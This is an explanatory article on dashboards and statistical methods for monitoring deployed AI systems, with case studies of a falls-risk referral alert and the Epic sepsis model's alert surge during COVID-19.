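# Dashboards for monitoring deployed AI systems: how operators see and control effects that change over time

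## What a monitoring dashboard shows, and why a system's effects change

A monitoring dashboard is a screen or set of regular reports that an organisation uses to track an AI system after launch. Hospitals use AI systems to score patients for risk, lenders to price loans, and welfare offices to choose which claims to check. Developers test these systems before launch, mostly on past data or in controlled settings. After launch, a system receives new kinds of cases, staff may or may not follow its advice, and other teams keep changing the software around it. Its effects on people can therefore change even when nobody has changed the model, the part of the system that learned from data to produce the scores or answers.

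The operator of a deployed system is the person or team responsible for its effects, with the authority to change or stop it. Front-line users act on single outputs, such as a nurse reading one patient's risk score or a caseworker opening one flagged file. A nurse can override a patient's score but usually cannot change the rule that decides which patients the system flags. Monitoring dashboards are for the operator, whose main concern is impact, the difference that using the system makes to people's outcomes compared with not using it.

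Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after deployment. They write that where monitoring exists, staff often do it by hand, at irregular intervals and in response to problems.

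### Monitoring as a control loop

Engineers describe the regulation of a machine or a chemical plant as a control loop, and the description also fits a deployed AI system. The operator judges the system's state from measurements, uses a control lever, and sees the effect in later measurements. A control lever is any setting or action that changes the system's impact, such as a threshold, a restriction of use, a shutdown, or a rollback to an earlier version. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) formalizes this comparison, with monitoring as the observer, interventions as the control inputs, and governance bodies as supervisors. Basir suggests choosing the smallest intervention that brings the measures back within agreed limits, because every lever reduces service or takes up staff time. The scheme is an abstraction, and Basir does not claim that it guarantees safe operation under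 every disturbance.

Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, a textbook on system safety, lists four conditions for controlling any process. The controller must have a goal, must be able to affect the system, must be able to observe its state, and must have a model of it, meaning here a working picture of how it behaves. Take a hospital whose AI system warns staff about patients likely to deteriorate, and remove one condition at a time:

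- If the hospital has never decided how many missed patients it will tolerate, the operator has no basis for an alert threshold, the value at which a measure triggers a warning.
- If nobody records what happens to flagged patients, the operator cannot notice that nurses have stopped responding.
- If the operator believes that fewer warnings mean healthier patients, a broken laboratory feed that suppresses warnings will look like good news.
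- If only the vendor can change the system's settings, the operator may understand the fault fully and still be unable to correct it.

A dashboard mostly supplies the observations. Leveson pays particular attention to the controller's beliefs about the system, because many accidents have followed from wrong ones. The software controlling the descent of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft, misread sensor noise as touchdown and shut down the engines too early. The captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry, left the mooring wrongly believing that the doors of the car deck were shut. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies this analysis to AI and likewise traces many losses to flawed or incomplete beliefs about the system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can also occur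 while every component in the loop works properly, if conditions around the loop produce an unsafe action.

The same alert can have several causes, each needing a different response. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes an online shop where a model predicts which customers are about to leave, and an alert reports a sudden drop in page visits by younger users. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers might have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the engineer should wait. A competitor's sale might have changed how younger customers behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a change in the data format might have corrupted the input, in which case somebody has to repair it. To choose between these responses, the engineer needs the campaign calendar, the data pipeline's error logs and some knowledge of the market. A dashboard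 that shows such records beside the measurements is therefore more useful than one that only adds statistics.

Delay weakens the control loop even when all its parts are present. Leveson distinguishes the time a control takes to respond, the time the process takes to react, and the interval between measurements. Suppose a lender learns after 90 days whether a borrower has missed payments, reviews the figures every 30 days, and needs 14 days to install a new threshold. A fault that begins today could affect applicants for 134 days. Delay can also mislead an operator who acts promptly. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, a set of lecture notes on Leveson's method, lists actions that come too late or stop too soon among unsafe control actions. An operator who rolls a system back, sees no improvement within a week, and restores the new version may have abandoned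 the right fix before its effect could show.

### Four things a dashboard can display

Dashboards can show service health, model performance, how people use the outputs, and impact. Service health covers whether the system is running, how quickly it responds, how many requests fail and what it costs. Ordinary software monitoring already measures these well, but they are not enough for an AI system. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its predictions or fairness get worse.

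Model performance is how closely a system's outputs match the ground truth, the outcome an operator checks a prediction against. For a system that predicts hospital readmission, the ground truth is whether the patient came back. This information can be late, expensive or missing, so Dolin and colleagues call for tests that need few confirmed outcomes. To interpret performance figures, operators also need a baseline, the level that counts as normal, and a way to tell a real change from ordinary week-to-week variation, such as a control chart.

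Measures of use track what front-line users do with a system's outputs. In an example from clinical practice, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes that senior clinicians and safety teams monitor clusters of overrides, the time staff take to process an output, and reports of near misses. These measures need interpretation, because a fall in overrides could mean that the outputs have improved or that tired staff have stopped checking them.

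A system's impact can change while everything else on the dashboard stays the same. Suppose a system flags 100 people a week, 40 of whom need help. A clinic can see 40 of the 100 and picks them at random. On average, 40% of the people it sees need help, so it helps 16 people a week (40 × 0.4). If the clinic then loses half its staff, it sees 20 people a week and helps 8 on average.

The model has not changed, and neither have the people it scores. It still flags 100 people a week, 40 of whom need help, so its precision is still 40%. Its sensitivity, the share of all people in need whom it flags, is also unchanged. The service runs without errors. An operator who looks only at service health and model performance would see a stable system in the week its benefit fell by half.

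If engineers retrained the model and raised its precision from 40% to 50%, the smaller clinic would help 10 people a week, still well short of 16. To help 16 people with 20 appointments, it would need a precision of 80% among the people it sees. The operator might get part of the way by sending the clinic the people with the highest scores first instead of a random selection, if higher scores do indicate greater need. Otherwise, the effective remedy is more staff, which the team that maintains the model probably does not control.

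Even the figure of 16 may overstate the system's impact, because some of those people might have reached the clinic without it, for instance through a family doctor. If 6 of them would have done so, the impact is 10. The clinic's own records don't show how many would have, so the operator needs a comparison with similar people, or a similar period, without the system. This is a large part of why dashboards show accuracy more often than impact.

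### Why effects change after launch

To separate the causes, let X be the information a system receives about a case, and Y the outcome it predicts. P(X) describes how common each kind of case is, and P(Y given X) is the probability of the outcome for a case of that kind.

| Cause | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input drift | The cases the system receives, P(X) | A hospital opens a maternity ward, and the system begins to score more young women. |
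| Concept drift | The relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y given X) | A new drug lowers the risk for patients whose test results look the same as before. |
| Surrounding software | The records, instructions or tools around the model | A new form leaves blank a field that the model uses. |
| Use | What front-line users do with the outputs | After many false alarms, nurses stop opening the warnings. |
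| Capacity | The staff, beds or money available for acting on the outputs | A clinic loses half its staff. |
| Feedback effect | Outcomes or data, through the system's own decisions | A warning leads to early treatment, the patient recovers, and the record counts the warning as a false alarm. |

Input drift and concept drift call for different responses. Suppose that a model correctly predicts a 10% risk of readmission for younger patients and 30% for older patients, and that one patient in five is older. The overall readmission rate is 14% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%). If the share of older patients then rises to one half, which is input drift, the overall rate rises to 20%. Each patient's score is still correct, but the hospital has more high-risk patients and may need a different threshold or more staff.

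Suppose instead that the mix of patients stays as it was at the start, but a programme of home visits cuts the older patients' risk to 15%. This is concept drift. The inputs haven't changed, so the model still gives older patients a risk of 30%, twice the true figure. A dashboard that tracks only inputs won't show this change. The operator can find the error only by comparing scores with outcomes, which means waiting for the outcomes. Leest and colleagues say that input drift might be harmless, whereas concept drift usually makes a model's performance worse and is hard to detect.

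Changes in surrounding software can look like either kind of drift. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), a clinical AI system changes when somebody updates its model, instructions or tools, or when the record templates it reads change. The people who edit a hospital's forms may not know that a model reads them. If an edit leaves a field blank, the result looks like a change in the patients on a monitoring chart. Retraining the model on the faulty data would build the fault into it.

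*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems within one large healthcare organisation, leaving out any system whose developers had retrained it or moved its thresholds. Performance after launch fell below the level shown in testing, and the decline was more strongly and consistently associated with changes in the availability and timing of data than with changes in the patient population. Calibration (the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates) often worsened before discrimination (the ability to rank patients who have the outcome above those who do not). Missing and late inputs gave early signs of trouble, while checks against outcomes lagged because the outcomes took time to enter the record. The study is observational and covers one organisation, so it cannot establish that the data problems caused the decline. The findings still give operators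 a reason to chart missing and late inputs, which they can count the same day.

Changes in use and capacity may not show up in the inputs or the scores, so *Keeping an Eye on AI* recommends that oversight staff consider a confusing interface, heavy workload and insufficient training as possible causes, as well as model drift.

Feedback effects, which researchers also call performativity, are a further difficulty because the system changes the evidence an operator would use to judge it. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) presents a test for these effects. The operator sets aside a batch of cases for an experiment on the system's interventions, and the test gives a yes-or-no answer on whether predictions in that setting affect outcomes. The answer may change over time, so the paper suggests repeating the test at regular intervals with a fresh batch of cases each time. In medicine or lending,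 those cases are people, and an operator would have to decide whether it is acceptable to vary their treatment for the sake of a measurement.

### What practitioners told NIST

The most direct account of how people in the field see these problems is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published it in March 2026 as AI 800-4. It draws on three online workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. One workshop had 33 staff of federal agencies, another had 26 invited specialists from outside government, and the third had 157 members of a NIST consortium. In all, about 200 outside experts took part. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the authors did the same with extracts from the papers.

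The result is a set of six categories of monitoring:

- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and its outputs are of high quality
- security: whether it is safe from attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it meets laws, standards and guidelines
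- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

Operational monitoring corresponds to service health, functionality roughly to model performance, and human factors partly to use. Impact, as in the clinic example, doesn't clearly fit any category. The large-scale category covers wide downstream effects, and a clinic that helps 8 people a week instead of 16 could easily fall outside it. Participants were also unsure about impact, and one asked "how to define impact?"

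Rao and colleagues think human factors may be relatively underexplored, because the challenges in this category were more varied than those in others and the topic made up a larger share of workshop remarks than of extracts from the literature. This evidence is suggestive at best, since different workshop participants might have produced different proportions. Still, the participants' specific complaints match the weak points of a control loop. They wanted to know how users change their behaviour as they work with a system, and felt that organisations made too little use of the usage data they already collect.

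Participants also complained about what happens after detection. One found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and another asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Better measurement would not answer these questions, which concern who has the authority to act and what controls they have. Some systems may have no such controls. A participant described open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as "impossible to retract" after release.

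Information about general-purpose models is also scattered. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the relevant data into model integration and usage, usage of particular applications, and impacts and incidents. A different company may hold each kind. Rao and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers did not know how customers used their models unless the customers chose to tell them.

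The NIST document concentrates on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), although it presents the concepts as relevant to other kinds of AI. It leaves out societal indicators and broader economic trends to keep the subject manageable. Its workshop quotations are reconstructed from notes, and because it is a record of views, it can show which problems practitioners raise but not how common each one is.

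A review of 94 academic and industry sources by Naveed and colleagues supports the complaint about response. Existing tools largely automate observation, detection and alerting, but investigation and response still depend heavily on people. There is little evidence that the tools work. Of 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluate monitoring in live use.

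## A falls-prevention alert: following patients from score to clinic

A health system in the Midwestern United States uses an AI model to find older people who are likely to fall after a visit to the emergency department. *Dashboarding to Monitor Machine-Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support Interventions* (Hekman et al., 2024) describes the dashboard the project team built to follow these patients. The dashboard counts how many people get from a risk score to an appointment at a clinic that can help them, but it has no accuracy figures.

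The model gives each eligible patient a score from 0 to 1 for the risk of returning to the emergency department within six months because of a fall. If the score is above a threshold, an alert interrupts the clinician who is entering the patient's discharge in the electronic record. The alert suggests a referral to an outpatient mobility and falls clinic, which the clinician can order or reject with one click. If the clinician orders the referral, schedulers contact the patient to arrange a visit. Clinicians and schedulers are the front-line users. The operator is the operational leadership team, which sets the risk threshold and reviews the system at weekly meetings.

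### The chain and the alluvial chart

The dashboard counts patients at five steps: eligible, flagged, referred, scheduled and seen. Eligible patients are 65 or older, are going home from the emergency department, and have a primary care doctor within the health system. *Effectiveness of an Emergency Department–Based Machine Learning Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Hekman, Cochran and colleagues, 2023), the protocol for a trial of the system, gives counts for the first two departments up to April 2023. The model flagged 1,326 visits. Clinicians wrote 394 referrals, about 30% of the flagged visits, for 339 patients, 45 of whom took up the referral.

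The 45 patients are 13% of the 339 referred, although the protocol gives the figure as about 15%. The protocol's abstract describes the 45 as having scheduled an appointment, so the number who attended may be lower. The clinic estimated that 80% of patients referred from other sources attend, and at that rate about 271 of the 339 would have come. A more accurate model could have picked out people at higher risk, but most of them would probably still not have come.

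An alluvial chart shows the whole chain in one picture. Patients enter at one side as a broad band, which divides at each step into narrower bands. The width of each band is proportional to the number of patients in it. One band might hold referred patients who booked a visit, while others hold those who declined, were already in physical therapy, or never answered the phone. A leader can see which step loses the most patients and the recorded reasons why.

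The dashboard calculates many rates per visit, including the referral rate, but some outcomes per patient. The alluvial chart needs a consistent unit, so the team counted patients. If a woman visits the department twice, receives two referrals and goes to the clinic once, counting referrals would record one failure even though she reached the clinic as intended. The team also corrected cases in which staff had cancelled an order as a duplicate although the patient had completed another referral.

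### Fitting the threshold to the clinic

The clinic could accept only a limited number of patients, so the leaders aimed for an average of five referrals a week. They control referrals by adjusting the risk threshold. They lower it when referrals run low, so that the model flags more people, and raise it when a busy emergency department could send more patients than the clinic can handle.

*Operationalizing a real-time scoring model to predict fall risk among older adults* (Engstrom, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team chose a setting. The research model used about 725 pieces of information per patient. Some of them, such as diagnosis codes that professional coders enter days later, aren't available at discharge. The first live model used 15. Its AUROC was 0.69 in validation, compared with 0.78 for the best research model. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random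 patient who later falls above a random patient who does not, so guessing would score 0.5.

Physicians cared less about this figure than about the number needed to treat, which is how many patients the clinic must treat to prevent one fall. For any threshold, the team could show its partners the expected referrals per week and the number needed to treat. The protocol assumes a 25% risk of a fall for patients near the threshold and cites earlier work in which referral from an emergency department cut the risk by 38%. That is a reduction of 9.5 percentage points, so the clinic must treat about 10 or 11 patients to prevent one fall. If the leaders lowered the threshold until patients near it had a 15% risk, the same 38% cut would be a reduction of 5.7 points, and the number needed to treat would rise to about 18.

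The threshold also has to account for how often clinicians refer flagged patients. If they refer 30%, the model must flag about 17 patients a week to produce five referrals. If they tire of the alerts and refer only 20%, it must flag 25. Leaders who keep adjusting the threshold to hold referrals at five can miss this decline, because the referral count stays level. The referral rate and the history of the threshold would both show it.

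Only some referred patients go to the clinic. At 13% uptake, five referrals a week bring in about two patients every three weeks, while at 80% they would bring in four a week. To get four patients a week at the lower rate, the leaders would need about 30 referrals and 100 flagged visits a week. Flagging that many visits would interrupt clinicians more often and include patients at lower risk. If uptake later recovered, the clinic would also have far more patients than it could see. The team chose to work on uptake instead, which was the better option.

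Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, warn that a threshold adjusted early or often can follow random noise. They recommend waiting before the first adjustment, moving the threshold in small steps, and limiting how often it changes. In one of their simulations, a heart-disease prevention programme can accept 30% of patients. The threshold stays at 10% risk for the first 400 patients, then changes after every 100, and settles at about 18%.

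The falls clinic gets so few referrals that random variation matters. If referrals arrive independently and average five a week, about one week in eight will have two or fewer. A team that lowered the threshold after each such week would be reacting to chance.

### What the dashboard revealed

The team found early on that schedulers recorded the reasons for cancelled referrals in three places. Some used the structured form, as they were supposed to, but most wrote a free-text comment, as the team had expected. Others unexpectedly used a separate scheduling note, so the team had to add those notes to its search. Software sorted the text by matching phrases such as "patient not interested", and a person confirmed the result. Without the scheduling notes, the chart would have shown some refusals and exclusions as unexplained losses.

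The reasons then pointed to different remedies:

- More patients than expected said that they weren't interested. The team rewrote the explanation of the referral in the discharge summary. Hekman and colleagues (2024) report early qualitative signs that this helped, but it was too recent to evaluate.
- Clinicians were referring people in hospice care, at the end of life, and the clinic did not complete those referrals. The team excluded hospice patients from the alert.
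- Some patients already attended the clinic. The team excluded them too.
- Some had received similar care in another health system, which the team could do nothing about.

None of these remedies required a better prediction. A hospice patient may well be at high risk of falling, so the score can be right even when the referral is inappropriate.

Clinicians rejected about 70% of the alerts, and the counts did not show why. For *Academic Detailing as a Health Information Technology Implementation Method*, Barton, Maru and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 resident physicians and advanced practice providers for ten minutes each. Ten generally agreed with the model's assessment of risk. Six thought only patients who had come in because of a fall were suitable for referral, two confused the clinic with a similarly named cardiology clinic, and three expected a laborious form, although the referral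 took two clicks. Some saw the alert only after their last visit to the patient's room and didn't want to go back to discuss it.

The interviewer corrected these misunderstandings on the spot. The researchers chose a small sample that included both frequent and infrequent users, so the interviews can't show how common each reason was. They do show that an operator would have been wrong to read every override as a disagreement with the model. Some users misunderstood which clinic the referral went to, and retraining the model would not have corrected that.

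### Separating a change from chance

The alluvial chart combines data from a whole period, so it is poorly suited to showing when something changed. The dashboard therefore also has control charts, which plot one step over time, such as the share of flagged patients whom clinicians refer. Each chart has a centre line at the baseline and a limit on either side. The limits are alert thresholds for the operator, because a point outside them suggests a cause other than ordinary variation. The team could use such a chart to check whether a talk at a faculty meeting had affected referrals.

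Suppose that 20% of referred patients normally complete a visit, and that a large programme refers 100 patients a week. Even if nothing changes, some weeks will have 17 completed visits and others 24. If p is the baseline and n the number of patients, and if patients decide independently, the standard deviation of the weekly proportion is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

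The usual limits lie three standard deviations from the baseline:

20% ± 3 × 4% = 8% and 32%.

A week at 12% is two standard deviations below the mean and raises no alarm. Chance alone produces a week that low or lower about once in 40 weeks, so an alarm at that level would sound more than once a year with nothing wrong. If the weekly figures follow a normal distribution, a single chart with three-sigma limits gives a false alarm in roughly one week in 370. A hospital with hundreds of charts would still get false alarms regularly.

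The wide limits make the chart slow to detect small lasting changes. If completion falls permanently from 20% to 16%, each week has only about a 0.6% chance of dropping below 8%, so the operator would wait more than three years on average for an alarm. The chart compares each week with the limits separately, so nearly every week can be below the baseline without triggering an alarm.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the shortfalls. The operator first picks a reference value halfway between the baseline and the fall that matters, here 18%. Each week the chart adds 18 minus the observed percentage to a running total. A good week reduces the total, but never below zero. In symbols, with x for this week's percentage and C for the total:

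C(this week) = max(0, C(last week) + 18 − x).

The operator also picks a total that triggers an alarm. A common choice is five standard deviations, here 20 points. The following weeks come from a programme whose completion rate has fallen to about 16%:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed, % | 17 | 14 | 19 | 13 | 16 | 15 | 18 | 14 | 15 |
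| Running total | 1 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 14 | 18 | 21 |

No week comes near the 8% limit, but the total passes 20 in week nine. With this setting, detecting a drop in completion to 16% takes about ten weeks on average, and a false alarm occurs about once in 900 weeks. If completion dropped to a steady 12%, the total would go 6, 12, 18, 24 and trigger the alarm in the fourth week.

The ordinary control chart is better for detecting a sudden collapse. If a fault stops every booking and completion drops to zero, that week's rate falls far below 8% and the chart raises an alarm immediately. The running total, if it started from zero, would reach only 18 that week and would not raise an alarm until the next. Many quality teams keep both charts for this reason.

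Small numbers weaken both methods. At the first emergency department, the model flagged about 16 visits a week and clinicians referred 30% of them. The standard deviation of a weekly referral rate is then 11 percentage points, which puts the lower three-sigma limit below zero, so clinicians could refer nobody for a week without setting off an alarm. Grouping the data into four-week periods gives limits of about 13% and 47%, but the operator then waits up to four weeks for each point. An operator with so few cases may do better with a rule for obvious failures, such as phoning the department after any week without a referral.

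### Why the dashboard leaves out accuracy

The model predicts whether a patient will fall within six months. A patient who goes home on 1 January can't be counted as a correct negative until July, so an accuracy figure shown at a weekly meeting would describe patients from half a year earlier. Because of this delay, Hekman and colleagues (2024) left accuracy off the dashboard and assigned it to separate analyses.

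The outcome data are also incomplete. Hekman, Maru and colleagues note in *Evaluation of falls detected by natural language processing algorithm* that definitions based on diagnosis codes underestimate how many visits follow a fall. *Performance of Natural Language Processing versus International Classification of Diseases Codes* explains that a doctor may code the hip fracture but not the fall that caused it, and codes for external causes aren't mandatory everywhere. Patients may also go to a different hospital, so the trial team plans to add insurance claims from Medicare, the US public insurer for older people. Feedback also distorts the count whenever the clinic prevents a fall.

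### Whether the tool prevents falls

Even full attendance at the clinic would not show whether patients fall less often. The trial addresses this with a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above a threshold with people just below it. *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2026) describes the method for medical readers. Suppose the threshold is a 25% risk. Patients at 24% and 26% are nearly alike, but only those at 26% trigger the alert. If they have clearly fewer falls, the alert and what follows from it are the likely cause, provided that nobody manipulates scores to get patients over the threshold.

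The leaders adjust the threshold in response to earlier patients, which complicates this comparison. To address this, the protocol groups patients by when they arrived. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues, whose work grew out of the falls project, developed a more general solution. They calculate the scores each patient would have had under the models and thresholds in force at other times, then compare patients whose full sets of scores are similar. For example, a person with a 12% risk might receive treatment when the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%, so similar patients from the two periods can be compared. In the simulated prevention programme, referral raised attendance by 24.7 percentage points at the final threshold, and the method estimated 24.0. The paper reports only simulations and has no results on falls.

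Low uptake may be a greater obstacle than the moving threshold. The protocol's power calculation, which estimates how likely the trial is to detect an effect, assumes that the intervention lowers the risk of a fall by 10 percentage points. But the trial compares flagged with unflagged patients, and up to April 2023 only 45 people had accepted the clinic's offer from 1,326 flagged visits (3.4%). If only those people benefit, by 10 points each, the average benefit among flagged patients is about 0.3 points. Even with 15,000 patients on each side of the threshold, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.5 points. The true effect could be larger, because uptake had begun to improve and clinicians may give flagged patients useful advice without a referral. Still, if the trial detects no effect, low attendance might explain that more than any failure of the clinic or the model.

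The registry entry for the trial, *Effectiveness of an Automated Falls-Risk Screening and Referral Tool*, listed a planned enrolment of 30,000 and a completion date of July 2026. When the investigators last updated it, in February 2026, the study was still recruiting and the third site had not begun. As of December 2026, they appear to have published no estimate of the effect on falls. *An electronic health record tool for exercise prescription may reduce fall rate* (Lai, 2026) summarises newer evidence from a randomised trial, in 22 practices, of a different tool that helps primary care doctors prescribe exercise. That result can't replace the missing estimate, because the setting, the intervention and the route to care all differ.

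### Predicting what a lever would do

Before the leaders lower the threshold, they can use existing records to count how many people the lower threshold would have flagged last month, because the model scores every eligible patient. The records don't show how clinicians and patients would have responded, because nobody below the threshold had an alert. A regression discontinuity estimate helps predict the effect of a small move, because it measures the alert's effect on patients close to the threshold. For other changes, an operator can use a log of decisions that were partly random.

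Microsoft built a general system for this in the 2010s. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe the Decision Service, which among other things chose news stories for the MSN homepage. For each decision it recorded the context x (such as the reader's location), the action a (the story shown), the reward r (1 for a click, 0 for none) and p, the probability with which it had chosen that action. From this log it could estimate how a different policy, or rule for choosing actions, would have performed. The estimate uses inverse-propensity scoring:

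estimated average reward = (1/N) × the sum of r/p over all decisions where the new policy would have chosen the recorded action.

N is the total number of decisions in the log, including those that don't match. Dividing by p corrects for how often the old policy took an action. If it took an action one time in four, each recorded case counts as four.

In an invented example based on the falls clinic's attendance problem, schedulers can phone a referred patient or send a letter. For each of 1,000 patients, a computer picks at random, choosing a phone call with probability 0.25 and a letter otherwise.

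| Age | Contact | p | Patients | Attended | Attended ÷ p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80 | Call | 0.25 | 100 | 40 | 160 |
| Over 80 | Letter | 0.75 | 300 | 30 | 40 |
| 80 or under | Call | 0.25 | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| 80 or under | Letter | 0.75 | 450 | 90 | 120 |

In the trial period, 190 of the 1,000 patients (19%) attended. To estimate attendance under a policy of phoning only the over-80s and writing to everyone else, the operator adds the first and last rows: (160 + 120)/1,000 = 28%. Phoning everyone also gives 28%, but takes 1,000 calls instead of 400. Sending everyone a letter gives 16%. The operator can compare these three policies from one log, even though the clinic never ran any of them.

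The estimates are uncertain, especially where p is small. The estimate of 160 comes from 40 people, each counted four times. By chance there could easily have been 35 or 45 people, making the estimate 140 or 180. If p were zero, because no one over 80 ever received a call, the log would contain no evidence about calling them, however many patients it covered.

A fixed risk threshold has this defect because a patient's score fully determines whether the alert fires. To use the method, the falls team would have to introduce chance, perhaps by flagging a random half of the patients in a narrow band around the threshold. A lottery in medical care needs ethical review and a good reason. It is easier to justify when the clinic can't take everyone and the patients in the band have nearly the same risk.

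The Decision Service showed its estimates for untried policies on a dashboard in real time. Operators could set it to roll back a new policy automatically if the policy did worse than the previous one would have done. On MSN, it made 33% of its decisions at random and waited ten minutes for a click. With falls as the reward, a clinic would have to wait six months for each result, so it would more likely use attendance.

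Agarwal and colleagues also describe a recording error that a hospital could easily repeat. MSN's editors sometimes locked a story in place, and a typical log would store the editors' story with the probability of the system's choice, making the estimate wrong. In the falls system, the log should record whether the alert appeared, with the clinician's response in a separate field. The estimates also describe the period when the data were collected, so they predict the future only if patients and staff keep behaving the same way.

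Some hospitals have run a simpler experiment, switching a system on and off in alternate weeks. Chen, Chokshi and colleagues did this for six weeks at NYU (*Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, 2020), with a system that hides reminders about shingles vaccination when the clinician is unlikely to respond. It hid about 44% of the reminders, and vaccine orders averaged 326 a week with the system on and 331 with it off. The difference was not statistically significant, but three weeks of each setting were too few to rule out a modest loss. The researchers compared total orders because, as they point out, no one can measure how a clinician would have responded to a hidden reminder.

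Statisticians now often combine inverse-propensity weights with a model that predicts the outcome, which usually makes the estimate less variable. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues compared weighting, with and without such a model, to their own method in 2,000 repetitions of each simulation, and their method had the smaller error. However, their simulations used strict thresholds with no random choice, which left little of the random variation that weighting relies on. Operators can use regression discontinuity where a threshold must stay strict, and randomised decisions with recorded probabilities for messages, phone calls and other actions that staff can fairly vary.

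## Sepsis warnings during COVID-19: changed hospitals and changed outcomes

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Mortality rises by about 4% with each hour of delay in treatment, according to research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff of sepsis earlier. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

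*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model worked at the University of Michigan's hospital. Every 20 minutes, it combined data from a patient's record, including the doctors' own orders, into a score from 0 to 100. A score of six or more triggered an alert to clinicians. The hospital's operations committee had chosen six from Epic's recommended range of five to eight. Epic owned the model, but the hospital was the operator because it could change the threshold or stop the alerts. Nurses and doctors were the front-line users.

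### More alerts from fewer patients

In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later measured the increase in alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, using a threshold of six at all four systems and counting at most one alert per patient per day.

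| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert more than doubled.

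An operator who charted only the number of alerts would have noticed this change late. One week after the first case, there were 911 alerts a day, within the previous nine weeks' range of 863 to 983. But the number of hospital patients was falling, and the share with an alert had risen to 10.6%, from between 8.5% and 9.6% during those nine weeks. A week later, the share had reached 15%, while the count was only 6% above its earlier peak. The count is still worth displaying because it shows how much work the alerts create for nurses, but the operator also needs the number of patients to judge whether the patients or the model have changed.

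Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many of the healthier patients were gone, but their absence can't account for the whole rise in the share of patients triggering alerts. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 6,634 patients, a share of 14%. The actual share was 21%. The additional 410 alerts a day came from sicker patients, mistakes by the model, or both.

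### Sicker patients or a failing model

The alert counts do not show that the model failed, because Wong and colleagues (2021) did not measure its accuracy, but later writers have sometimes treated the episode as a clear failure. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a 2024 review, states that a widely used sepsis system had to be deactivated during the pandemic because it could not adapt to changing patient demographics. Wong and colleagues point out that more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have identified seriously ill people. But even a correct alert could be unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their responses mostly for bacterial sepsis and the cause was now often a virus.

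A few additional displays would have helped to separate the explanations:

| Display | Sicker patients, sound model | Same patients, more false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with an alert | Rises | Rises |
| Intensive care transfers and deaths per 100 patients | Rise | Stay level |
| Sepsis rate among patients with the same score | Stays level | Falls |
| Share of alerts that a doctor confirms on review | Stays level or rises | Falls |

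Both things can happen at once. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis. In a hospital where 20% do, the model may underestimate the risk even if it still ranks patients correctly. Dolin and colleagues therefore recommend testing separately for a change in the patients and for a fall in performance, then looking for the groups in which errors are concentrated. In 2020 an operator could have started by comparing patients with and without COVID-19.

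Reviewing a sample of alerts is the quickest of these checks, but small samples give only rough estimates. An earlier evaluation at Michigan, which Dutta and colleagues cite, found a precision of 12%. If doctors reviewed 100 alerts, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points. They could detect a drop in precision to 2%, but easily miss a drop to 9%.

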